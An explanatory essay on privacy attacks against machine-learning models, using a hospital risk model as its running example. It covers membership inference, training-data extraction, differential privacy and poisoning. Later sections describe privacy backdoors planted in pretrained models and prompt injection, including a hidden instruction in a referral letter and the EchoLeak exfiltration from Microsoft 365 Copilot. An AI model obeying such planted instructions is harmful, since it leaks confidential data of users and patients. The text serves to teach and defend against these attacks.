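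### Why overfitting is not required

Overfitting makes membership inference easier. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss correlates with the attack's success closely enough to be a useful warning sign that takes little computation.

But a model can leak without overfitting much. Carlini and colleagues found pairs of models with identical gaps between training and test accuracy in which one model was 100 times more vulnerable than the other. Their more accurate models also tended to be more vulnerable.

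A model that overfits very little can still reveal some of its training records, because overfitting is measured as an average over all of them. Suppose training on the hospital's 1,000 patients lowers the loss by 2 for ten of them and has no detectable effect on the loss for the other 990. The average drop is only 0.02, so the model appears to overfit very little, but those ten patients may be easy to identify. Carlini and colleagues tested what makes records stand out by adding 1,000 unusual images at a time to a training set. The more unusual the images were, the easier it was to detect that the model had trained on them, and images with deliberately wrong labels were the easiest to detect. Patients with rare combinations of illnesses are probably easier to detect too.

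Yeom and colleagues give a more contrived proof that good performance on new data cannot guarantee that a model keeps its training data secret. A dishonest developer uses a secret key to create fake records from each real one and adds them to the training data. To test whether a particular record was used in training, an accomplice with the key queries the model with the matching fake inputs and checks whether it returns the planted answers. Yeom and colleagues tried this on image classifiers and identified the training records almost perfectly, with little loss of accuracy in the classifiers. The attack requires a corrupt developer, so it provides little evidence about ordinary models.

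Better training may not remove the problem either. Carlini and colleagues cite research, begun by Vitaly Feldman, suggesting that some memorisation may be necessary for the best accuracy. Differential privacy can limit what any attacker learns about whether a record was in the training data, though it often makes the model somewhat less accurate.

### Training data extraction

Membership inference only tests whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that training data extraction doesn't require the attacker to have the record, so it can reveal facts the attacker did not know to look for.

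Language models are the natural target because they return text, which can include passages from their training documents. The hospital's risk model returns only one number per query, so an attacker would have to piece a record together from many scores. Developers train a language model to give a high probability to each next word in the training documents, and one way for it to do this is to memorise them.

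Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, carried out the first such attack on a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and is small by today's standards. They generated large amounts of text from the model and looked for passages to which GPT-2 gave a surprisingly high probability, for instance compared with a smaller model. They needed a comparison because a model also gives a high probability to repetitive text that it has not memorised. This search is a form of membership inference on the model's own output.

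The researchers shortlisted 1,800 passages and asked OpenAI to check them against the training data. OpenAI confirmed 604, about a third. For the best of the 18 search methods, it confirmed 67 per cent. Most of the memorised text was harmless, such as news headlines, software licences and error logs. But 46 non-news passages named individuals, and 32 passages contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. One gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

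These figures describe a shortlist, so they do not measure how often an ordinary user would see memorised text. They also do not show that an attacker could recover a chosen person's details, because Carlini and colleagues took whatever they could find. But the researchers believed they had greatly underestimated how much GPT-2 had memorised. To avoid doing harm, they worked only with text from the public web, so the study demonstrates the mechanism without exposing secrets.

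Carlini and colleagues separate worrying cases of memorisation from harmless ones by counting how many training documents contain the memorised string. A string is "$k$-eidetic memorised" if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most $k$ training documents. A model that can spell a common word has memorised it with a very large $k$, which is harmless. But GPT-2 also reproduced the usernames of six people from a chat that appeared in only one training document, so $k=1$.

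GPT-2 was more likely to reproduce text that was repeated often in its training data, and larger versions reproduced more of it. One training document contained many web addresses, each repeated a different number of times. The largest version reproduced every tested address that appeared at least 33 times, the medium version reproduced about half of those, and the smallest reproduced none. As with membership inference, reproducing training data did not depend on heavy overfitting, since GPT-2's loss on its training data was only about 10 per cent lower than on other text.

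A model can reveal training data even when no one is attacking it. Carlini and colleagues found at least one memorised training example among 1,000 samples that OpenAI had published to show what GPT-3 could do. The earlier GPT-2 also reproduced text that publishers had since taken off the web, so deleting the original page did not remove the text from the model.

### Property inference

The shadow-model method also works, with little change, for property inference, in which an attacker tries to learn something about the training set as a whole. An attacker who wants to know whether most of the hospital's patients smoked can train one group of models on mostly smokers and another on mostly non-smokers, then check which group the network's model resembles.

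In their paper on membership inference, Carlini and colleagues mention a classifier, trained on logs from machines that handle bitcoin, that can reveal whether the machines had received fixes for Meltdown and Spectre, two serious processor flaws. That information would help someone break into the machines, but it isn't about any person. Property inference can therefore breach confidentiality without violating privacy in any of its three ordinary senses, although the NIST taxonomy lists it as a privacy compromise.

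### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, nobody knew how well the strongest membership inference attacks work on large language models, because training hundreds of shadow models of that size takes too much compute. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used the likelihood-ratio attack on them.

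They mainly report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Blind guessing gives 0.5. When they trained models in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to the model's size, the attack beat guessing, but its highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The AUC for the largest model was only 0.553. More passes over the same data made the attack more successful. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

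This is fairly reassuring about typical records but less so about unusual ones. AUC is an average of the kind that Carlini and colleagues criticised, and an attack with a low AUC can still identify a few people with confidence. Hayes and colleagues also found that guesses about individual records could flip depending on the random order of the training data. Their largest model is far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

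More surprisingly, Hayes and colleagues found that the records most vulnerable to membership inference were still hard to extract. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes membership inference as the most general form of leak and extraction as a stronger attack. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 records that the membership inference attack rated most likely to be in the training data, of which 713 really were. They could not extract any of the 713 with meaningful probability, and the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. The model had only 140 million parameters, so the test doesn't show that extraction from large models is impractical, but it does suggest that a hospital should test for the two leaks separately.

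Earlier studies had reported much better results on language models, with AUCs of around 0.8. Many of them compared documents from before a model's training cutoff with documents from after it. This breaks the game's rule that members and non-members must come from the same population. If the hospital's members were all discharged in 2023 and the non-members in 2025, anyone could spot many non-members without querying the model, by looking for drugs that came onto the market in 2024.

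In *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) checked six datasets from such studies with a simple classifier that used only the words in each document. Members and non-members differed strongly in all six. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) also separated members from non-members without using the model, and concluded that the existing evaluations "cannot be trusted". Hayes and colleagues note that the attacks from the earlier studies often barely beat guessing in controlled tests.

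*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) takes the criticism further, arguing that nobody can tell how well any attack works in practice without a proper sample of how models behave when they have not trained on the record. A patient who wants to prove that the network used her record would need to know how often her test gives a positive result for models that never used it, and she usually can't find out. This is a serious obstacle to proving misuse from outside, but much less of one for the network, which can set aside random records before training and test its own model against them. The criticism does not undermine the older results of Shokri and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues, because they divided their data at random.

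In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a way to run fair tests on existing language models. Some developers publish their training data along with versions of the model saved during training. For each saved version, text the model had already processed is member data and text it processed later is non-member data, and both come from the same distribution. Wang and colleagues used this method to test about six published attacks on models with up to 7 billion parameters. The method does not work for commercial models whose developers keep the training data secret.

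The clearest recent evidence from deployed models concerns books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that models produced long passages matching published books almost word for word. The study counts a passage only if it is so long and so close to the original that memorisation is by far the most plausible explanation. This standard probably misses some memorised text, but it should exclude chance resemblances. The results may not carry over to patient records, partly because a popular book may appear many times in the training data. But the study shows that commercial models still memorise some of their training data.

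Personal data in a chatbot's answer can be memorised training data or something entered earlier in the same conversation. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) separate the two in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*. They cite tests in which a 2023 version of GPT-4 disclosed email addresses in 0, 51 or 84 per cent of trials, depending on how hard the testers pushed. The testers had supplied those addresses, so the figures don't measure memorisation. The taxonomy gives memorisation its worst severity score from a 30 per cent recovery rate, compared with 60 per cent for data from the conversation. It is stricter about memorisation because someone who types in personal data has some idea of the exposure, while people in the training data usually have none.

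### What the attacker was allowed to do

The clinician who found out about the neighbour's stay on the addiction ward had a valid account and asked about a patient of the clinic. The network permitted every query, and the clinician never opened a file in its archive. Shokri and colleagues likewise attacked the commercial services only through their standard interfaces.

The information was already in the model's parameters, so stricter access control on the patient database would not have stopped the leak. Safeguards against this kind of leak have to change the training or the model's answers. For example, the network could remove duplicate records before training, or round the risk scores so that each answer reveals less. But a rounded score is less useful to a clinician deciding whether a patient can safely go home.

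A defender of the triad can still call the leak a failure of confidentiality, since the clinician had no permission to learn who had been on the addiction ward.

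## What does differential privacy promise that secrecy does not?

No useful model can meet the standard of secrecy that cryptographers set for encryption, so the network cannot hold its model to that standard, even if the clinician's discovery about the neighbour is a failure of confidentiality. The best-known alternative is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the distribution of an algorithm's outputs.

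### Why a model can't keep secrets the way a cipher does

The cryptographers' standard is semantic security, which Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined in the early 1980s. An encryption scheme meets it if seeing the encrypted message doesn't help someone without the key learn anything useful about the original. When the network emails a clinic a record encrypted this way, the clinic can read the whole record, but an eavesdropper learns nothing useful about its contents from the intercepted message.

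This works because the recipient has a key that the eavesdropper lacks. The hospital's model has no such key. Clinicians are supposed to learn from its answers, and one of them may be snooping on a neighbour. Cynthia Dwork's *Differential Privacy* (2006) made this point about databases that answer statistical questions, where the user and the adversary are "one and the same". If an attacker could learn nothing new from the answers, neither could a clinician.

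In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a similar standard for such databases, that access should reveal nothing about a person that one couldn't learn without it. Dwork proved that no useful database can guarantee this. In her example, the broadcaster Terry Gross's exact height is secret, and a database gives women's average heights by nationality. Someone who has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to work out her height, whether or not she is in it.

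The general proof turns the useful part of a release into a key. In a simplified version, the network publishes how many patients returned last year, and nobody outside can predict whether the number will be odd or even. Let $w$ be 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even, and let $y$ be 1 if the neighbour was on the addiction ward and 0 if not. An insider who knows both gives the clinician a tip,

$$z = y \oplus w$$

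which is 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. The tip is worthless alone, because $w$ is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Once the network publishes the count, the clinician knows $w$ and can recover $y$.

Adding noise to the count would defeat this simple version. But *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) gives the full proof, which uses tips that still work with a noisy release, as long as it is accurate enough to be useful.

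An obvious objection is that an insider who knows the neighbour's secret could simply tell the clinician. Dwork and Naor concede that their adversary is arguably contrived, and the proof doesn't establish how often such leaks happen. It does rule out promising that nobody can use a model to infer anything new about a person. If confidentiality meant that, every useful model would be at risk of breaching it.

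### Harm from the findings and harm from taking part

Differential privacy makes a narrower promise. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, explains it with the example of a smoker called Mary. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. The study has harmed her, but her premiums would have risen whether or not it included her record. The study may also help her if its finding persuades her to quit.

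Dwork and Roth (2013) hold in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that such a study has not leaked the smoker's information. Differential privacy protects people from the consequences of having their records in the data, but not from the consequences of the study's findings. Shokri and colleagues made the same distinction when they tested membership inference.

One can reasonably object to this choice about what to count. If an insurer infers from general patterns and her medication list that Mary has a drinking problem, she may find its use of that information outrageous. Differential privacy does not protect her from this, because the insurer could have made the same inference without her record in the training data.

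### The definition

Training here involves chance, so the same records can produce many different models. Write $M$ for the training procedure, $D$ for the network's records and $D'$ for the same records with one removed. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

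and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. In words, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. The set $S$ can be anything an observer cares about, such as all the models that give the neighbour a risk above 40 per cent.

The privacy budget is $\varepsilon$, and smaller values are stricter. Suppose an insurer using the model would have a 10 per cent chance of rejecting a patient if her record were not in the training data. Ignoring $\delta$, including her record could raise that chance to at most about 11 per cent with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, or about 27 per cent with $\varepsilon = 1$. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ were both zero, training would have to behave identically whatever the records contained, so the network would learn nothing from them.

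Dwork's 2006 definition of differential privacy had no $\delta$. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017) describes $\delta$ as a probability of failure, where failure means a loss of privacy rather than accuracy. A network that published one randomly chosen record out of 1,000 would satisfy differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/1{,}000$. To make the guarantee meaningful, $\delta$ should therefore be far smaller than one over the number of records.

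### Noise, and how the budget runs out

Statistics about large groups can expose one person. Dwork and Roth imagine an analyst who asks a medical database how many people have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. Subtracting the second answer from the first shows whether X has the trait.

Random noise in each answer prevents this. One person can change a count by at most 1, and Dwork showed that adding noise from a suitable distribution with a scale of $1/\varepsilon$ then guarantees $\varepsilon$-differential privacy. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14, which hides one person well. But an analyst who asked the same question 100 times and averaged the answers would cut that to about 1.4. The privacy budget therefore has to cover all the answers together. If one answer can multiply a probability by $e^{\varepsilon}$, then $k$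 answers can multiply it by $e^{k\varepsilon}$, so 100 answers at 0.1 each use a budget of 10.

Dwork and Roth cite a general result that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy, no matter how the owner protects the data.

Noisy gradient training applies the same idea to each step of training:

1. The program picks a random batch of patients.
2. For each patient $i$ in the batch, it calculates the gradient $g_i$, which gives the direction in which changing the parameters would alter the error on that record fastest.
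3. It shortens, or clips, any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to $C$, and adjusts the parameters accordingly.

With $B$ patients per batch, a step size $\eta$ and a noise level $\sigma$, one step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\Big(\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \text{clip}_C(g_i) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\Big)$$

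Clipping matters most for unusual records. Without it, the patient with the rare combination of illnesses might change the parameters much more than anyone else, and the noise would have to be large enough to hide that change. Capping each record's influence also limits the harm a single poisoned record can do.

Each training step uses some of the privacy budget, and software called a privacy accountant tracks the total. Choosing batches at random reduces how much each step uses, because any given patient is absent from most steps.

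The definition covers the model's parameters themselves, so, as Abadi and colleagues note, the guarantee holds however many queries an attacker makes, and even if the attacker can inspect the model's internals. The network uses more of its privacy budget only when it goes back to the records, for example to train next year's version or a second model that predicts length of stay. Patients also appear in other organisations' databases. Dwork calls the choice of $\varepsilon$ "a social question", complicated by the way privacy losses build up over a lifetime.

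### The limit on membership inference

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Take $S$ to be the set of models that would make the clinician guess that the neighbour's record was in the training data. If it was, the probability of landing in $S$ is the attack's true-positive rate. If it wasn't, that probability is the false-positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

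$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta$$

No attack can exceed this limit, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. With a negligible $\delta$, the ratio of the two rates is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, and this ratio multiplies an attacker's odds. The table gives the limits for an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and for an attacker who starts out believing there is a 1 per cent chance that someone's record was used.

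| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Most members the attack can find | Highest the 1% suspicion can rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

At $\varepsilon = 8$ the formula above gives a limit of 298 per cent, which rules nothing out. The table therefore uses the limit from applying the definition to the opposite guess, "not a member", though this still rules out almost nothing. The likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues found 8.4 per cent of members in the photograph model at this false-positive rate. An $\varepsilon$ below about 4.4 would have guaranteed a lower percentage.

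Measured leakage is often far below the limit, partly because the limit covers the worst case. Papernot stresses that such guarantees hold whatever the attacker knows and can do. The attacker may know every other record in the training set and, with noisy gradient training, may have watched the parameters change during training. A clinician with a query account has much less information. The limit must also hold for the most unusual possible record, while the patient with the broken wrist barely affects the model. In addition, the accountant calculates an upper bound on the loss, which can exceed the true loss.

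The theorem guarantees strong protection only when $\varepsilon$ is small. If a developer trains a model with $\varepsilon = 8$ and finds no leak in tests, the model may well be fairly safe, but the evidence for that is mostly the tests, and a better attack could find a leak they missed.

### What the guarantee cost in 2025 and 2026

Small values of epsilon make language models harder to train, and Google's VaultGemma gives an idea of how much harder. According to Google, it was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy when it was released in September 2025. It has 1 billion parameters, fewer than the largest version of GPT-2 had in 2019.

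The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2.0$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. The source data contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 13 billion such sequences, so $\delta$ is roughly one over the number of sequences. The publish-one-record example suggests that $\delta$ should be smaller than this. But this is probably a minor weakness, because Abadi and colleagues say that the possibility that noisy training plainly reveals a record may be a shortcoming of the theory rather than of the algorithm.

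Each training step used about 518,000 sequences, and training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's chips. The batches were this large because the program adds noise to each batch's total, and the noise distorts a step less when the batch contains more sequences. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, advise developers to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would without differential privacy.

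The table compares VaultGemma's scores on three standard tests with those of two models that have no privacy guarantee.

| Test | VaultGemma (1B) | Gemma 3 (1B) | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-E (easier school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The gap varies widely between tests. On SIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, VaultGemma scored 46.2 and Gemma 3 49.3. The gap was largest in general knowledge, which makes sense because a model has to learn many individual facts to do well at it.

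The loss also shows up as false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and checked what share of their claims the real Wikipedia article supported. On science topics, the figure was 39.5 per cent for VaultGemma and 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1 per cent, although its training data predated the articles. Gemma 3 is a newer design, so some of its lead may be unrelated to privacy. But Gemma 2, which shares VaultGemma's data mixture and has about twice as many parameters, scored 50.3 per cent.

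A hospital would be more likely to fine-tune an existing model, training it further on its own records. Ramesh and colleagues tested this with a 6-billion-parameter model and recent articles about AI. Fine-tuning without noise raised the share of supported claims from 32.9 to 37.7 per cent. With $\varepsilon = 16$ the share was 33.8 per cent, and with $\varepsilon = 8$ it was 31.6 per cent. At $\varepsilon = 8$, then, the benefit of fine-tuning was gone, even though a budget that loose guarantees little about membership. The scores come from an automatic checker that often disagreed with human judges, though the judges also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

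In a smaller experiment, the same team trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each pass through the data. At $\varepsilon = 30$, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for GPT-2 to learn it, and at 13 or below it learned none of them. This is partly what differential privacy is meant to do, since it should hide a fact found in a single record. But the private models often produced something false in place of the fact.

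### When one person's facts appear in many records

A guarantee for one record becomes weaker for a person who has several. If removing one record can change a probability by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, removing $c$ of them can change it by

$$e^{c\varepsilon}$$

If a patient's five admissions are stored as separate records, a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ per record gives the patient an effective budget of 5. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the limit on the attack's true-positive rate then rises from 0.27 per cent to about 15 per cent. Dwork expected the protection to weaken as groups of records grow, because statistical databases are meant to reveal facts about large groups. She was thinking of groups of people, but the arithmetic is the same when all the records belong to one person.

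For VaultGemma, a fact that appears in four sequences has an effective budget of 8, which guarantees almost nothing. Google also repeated some documents in the training data. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues write that a single document could appear up to seven times, though fewer than three for most sources, and that the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units. A passage from a single web page could therefore have an effective budget as high as 14.

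Google tested VaultGemma for memorisation and found none. The researchers took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. Every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some text in this kind of test. But the samples were spread evenly over the data, so they will mostly be passages that appear once, which the guarantee protects best.

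Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested models on passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The size of the difference is hard to interpret, because the researchers could not confirm that the passages were in Google's training data, and because Gemma 2 is the larger model and larger models tend to memorise more. Still, the result is consistent with a per-sequence guarantee, which allows a model to memorise text that appears in many sequences.

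The hospital can fix part of this by treating all of one patient's records as a single unit, so that $D$ and $D'$ differ by a whole person. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting each user is the better choice where data clearly belong to particular users. This protection normally needs more noise or stricter clipping. It also doesn't cover facts about a patient in someone else's file. A mother's family history may record that her son has haemophilia, and removing the son's records would leave that entry in place. For text from the web, nobody has a reliable list of which passages concern which person.

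### A limit that applies to authorised users

Unlike confidentiality, differential privacy does not distinguish between authorised and unauthorised people. Abadi and colleagues observe that its techniques generally give the same access to anyone who asks, and the limit on what can be learned applies equally to a clinician with a valid account and a thief who has copied the parameters. The protection is also a matter of degree. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the clinician may still learn a little about whether the neighbour was on the addiction ward, and the network has to decide how much is acceptable.

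Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect the result. A healthcare network that trained its model with a strict privacy budget could publish the parameters, and the guarantee to the patients in the data would still hold. A network that trained without noise would offer no such guarantee, even if its access control were flawless. Both would still have to secure their archives, because noise added in training doesn't protect the original records.

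## Is privacy more tightly bound to security in machine learning than in ordinary software?

Noisy training protects patients by capping each record's influence, and the same cap limits the harm one poisoned record can do. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) states that "data privacy and integrity are intimately connected". It adds that researchers have long studied this connection in other areas of computer security, so the link alone does not set machine learning apart.

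Attacks that turn an integrity failure into a leak are common in ordinary software. The mathematics that links leaks to poisoning comes from statistics and applies to a published average as well as to a model. Defences that undermine each other even without an attacker are more likely to be particular to machine learning.

### Attacks that turn writing into reading

Suppose the hospital network's website has a box for finding a doctor by surname, and the program pastes the visitor's text into an SQL database command. A visitor who types a fragment of a command instead of a surname can make the database return every patient's file. This attack is called SQL injection. The visitor violates integrity by altering the command, and the altered command breaches confidentiality.

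Tramèr and colleagues mention a subtler example from cryptography, the padding oracle attack. An eavesdropper who can't read an encrypted message alters it slightly, sends it on, and watches whether the recipient's computer reports a formatting error. After sending enough altered messages, the eavesdropper can work out the whole text from which ones cause errors. They call it a central tenet of computer security that "one cannot obtain any privacy without integrity".

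They then tested whether the tenet holds for training data. Their attacker adds some records to the training set once, before training, and afterwards can only query the finished model. A partner clinic is in this position when its readmission reports go into the next round of training. A clinician there wants to know whether the network has a neighbour's record.

The clinician needs the neighbour's real record to make as much difference as possible to the model. Submitting many copies of the record would not help, because the model would then memorise it whether or not the network already had it.

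For example, suppose a simple model finds the three past patients most similar to a new one and predicts the outcome that at least two of them had. The neighbour did return to hospital. The clinic submits two exact copies of the neighbour's record, one labelled "returned" and the other "did not return". It also submits a very slightly different record labelled "did not return". The clinician then queries the model about the neighbour.

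If the network has the real record, the three closest matches are that record and the two copies, and "returned" wins two votes to one. If it doesn't, the third false record takes its place and "did not return" wins two votes to one. As long as no other patient is this similar, the answer always shows whether the network has the record.

Neural networks don't count votes, so Tramèr and colleagues used a cruder version on them, adding several copies of the target record, all with the same wrong label. Training on these copies pushes the model towards the wrong answer for that record. If the training data also contains the correctly labelled original, the original becomes an outlier and so has a large influence on the model.

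One test image was a photograph of a ship. Without poisoning, the model's confidence in the right answer was at least 99.98 per cent whether or not it had trained on the photograph. With 16 mislabelled copies in the training data, the confidence was between 0.4 and 28.5 per cent if the original was also there, and at most 2.4 per cent if it was not. An attacker who sees a confidence above 2.4 per cent can therefore be fairly sure that the model trained on the original.

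The table gives their main results. The first three rows show how many targets the attack correctly identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

| Test | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of randomly chosen photographs (8 false copies each) | 7% | 59% |
| Membership of the 5% of photographs that were hardest to detect (4 false copies each) | 0.1% | 43% |
| Identifying women in census data from their other answers (16 false copies each) | 1% | 30% |
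| Typical number of guesses needed to find a six-digit secret in a language model's training text | 9,018 | 230 |

Eight false copies made up about 0.03 per cent of the training data. If an attacker starts with a 1 per cent suspicion that someone's record is in the data, a positive result raises it to about 41 per cent without poisoning and about 86 per cent with poisoning.

Poisoning matters most for the privacy of ordinary patients. Without it, membership inference mainly threatens people with unusual records, so a patient with a broken wrist has little to fear. But an attacker who can add records about that patient to the training data can make his record an outlier, which removes the protection he had from being typical.

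In the census experiment, poisoning may have created a leak that did not exist before. Without poisoning, the attack did worse than guessing from general patterns among other people, so the model did not appear to reveal anything more about the individuals in its training data. With four or more false copies, the attack did better than guessing from those patterns.

These attacks require demanding conditions. The clinician must know the neighbour's record fairly well, although in the image tests a similar photograph worked almost as well as the exact one. To get the best result on the six-digit secret, the attacker also had to choose the text just before it in the training data. The language models were small variants of GPT-2 trained on about 3 million tokens, and the poison made up about 0.3 per cent of that text. The same share of a modern training set would be enormous, so the result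 doesn't show that the attack would be practical against a leading commercial model. A hospital that trains a small model on a few thousand records is much closer to the experimental conditions.

### Why access control misses the attack

Papernot and colleagues wrote in 2016 that privacy during training is "a traditional access control problem", and left it out of their survey.

This is still right about stolen files. It is also technically consistent with *Truth Serum*, because the leak occurs later, when the clinician queries the finished model. But the clinic prepared the leak during training, using its permission to submit its own reports. A network that checks only who can read its archive would miss the attack, because the attack depends on permission to add records, which security engineers would normally treat as an integrity question.

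The problem remains even when cryptography enforces access control perfectly. Two hospitals can train a model together using secure multiparty computation, which lets each contribute data without showing it to the other. This method guarantees that the computation reveals nothing except its result, but the result is a model, which may itself reveal a good deal about the training data.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this case by letting the attacker supply half of the training data. The attacker gave all its images the same label, which made most of the victim's images look like outliers. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, this poisoning raised the share of the victim's images that the attacker could identify from 9 to 16 per cent. To identify half of them, the attacker had to accept a false-positive rate of 24 per cent without poisoning, but only 3 per cent with it. A dishonest hospital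 could supply bad data while following the protocol exactly, and the cryptographic guarantee would still hold.

Ordinary software has no close parallel to the attack in *Truth Serum*, which exploits the way a model learns from everybody's records. The model is working as intended when it learns this way, whereas SQL injection relies on a bug that the programmer can fix.

### Tampered pretrained models

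A hospital that wants a language model to summarise discharge letters will probably download a pretrained one and fine-tune it on its own letters. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) shows that someone who tampers with a model's parameters before it is downloaded can recover individual examples from the data used to fine-tune it.

One attack uses the way training adjusts parameters. The attacker sets some of the parameters as a trap that reacts to an input during fine-tuning. The resulting adjustment writes a copy of the input into the parameters and closes the trap, so that later training steps don't overwrite the copy. The attacker thus causes the copying deliberately, instead of relying on whatever the model happens to memorise during ordinary training.

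Another paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors: Enhancing Membership Inference through Poisoning Pre-trained Models* (2024), describes tampering that makes membership inference on the fine-tuning data much more precise. It reports that the method works on image models and two common types of language model, and recommends that developers publish checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. A checksum would expose an altered copy uploaded under the original name, but it can't help if the original developer is dishonest.

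Supply-chain attacks like these also occur in ordinary software, where a tampered library can copy patient files and send them to a stranger. Running the software on a computer with no outside connection stops that theft, because the library has to transmit the files. Tampered parameters instead store the letters inside the model, and the hospital exposes them when it shares the model or lets others query it.

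Feng and Tramèr also found that tampering with a pretrained model can make differentially private training leak close to the theoretical maximum. Many developers accept a loose privacy budget because measured leakage is usually far below that maximum, but this relies on the attacker being weak. Feng and Tramèr conclude that it is unsafe when the pretrained model comes from an untrusted source.

### Planted instructions

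Prompt injection can cause a leak without involving the training data. Suppose the network gives its doctors an assistant, built on a language model, that can read incoming letters, open patient files and send messages. An outsider sends a referral letter containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to look up another patient and send that patient's file to an outside address. When a doctor asks for a summary of the letter, the model receives the request and the hidden instruction as one stretch of text and may act on both.

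Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described attacks of this kind in *Not What You've Signed Up For*, including ones that steal a user's data. In 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a working example, which it named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email led Copilot to put confidential details into the web address of an image, and loading the image sent those details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

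Of the machine learning attacks, this one most resembles an attack on ordinary software. Tramèr and colleagues mention old browsers that let an attacker read a victim's other emails by sending the victim a specially written one. Since 1988, security engineers have used the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its own permissions. The assistant fits this description because it was allowed to open the files and the outsider wasn't.

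Developers can prevent SQL injection more reliably than prompt injection. They send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as part of a command. A language model has no equivalent channel that reliably separates instructions from data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre drew this contrast in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), and warned that developers may never fix prompt injection as completely. The network can still limit the damage with ordinary access control, by restricting which files the assistant can open while it reads outside letters and where it can send messages.

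### Defences that weaken each other

A defence that protects one security property can weaken another, even when nobody attacks. Backups protect a hospital against losing its records but create more copies for a thief to steal. Locking an account after five wrong passwords protects confidentiality but can shut out a nurse who has forgotten hers. These conflicts are easy to foresee from the design and can usually be fixed separately, for example by encrypting the backups.

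In machine learning, the best-known conflict involves adversarial training, the standard defence against adversarial examples such as the clinic's changed billing code. During training, the program looks for the small change to each record that does the most damage, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the changed record:

$$\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|v\| \le r} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + v),\, y_i\big)$$

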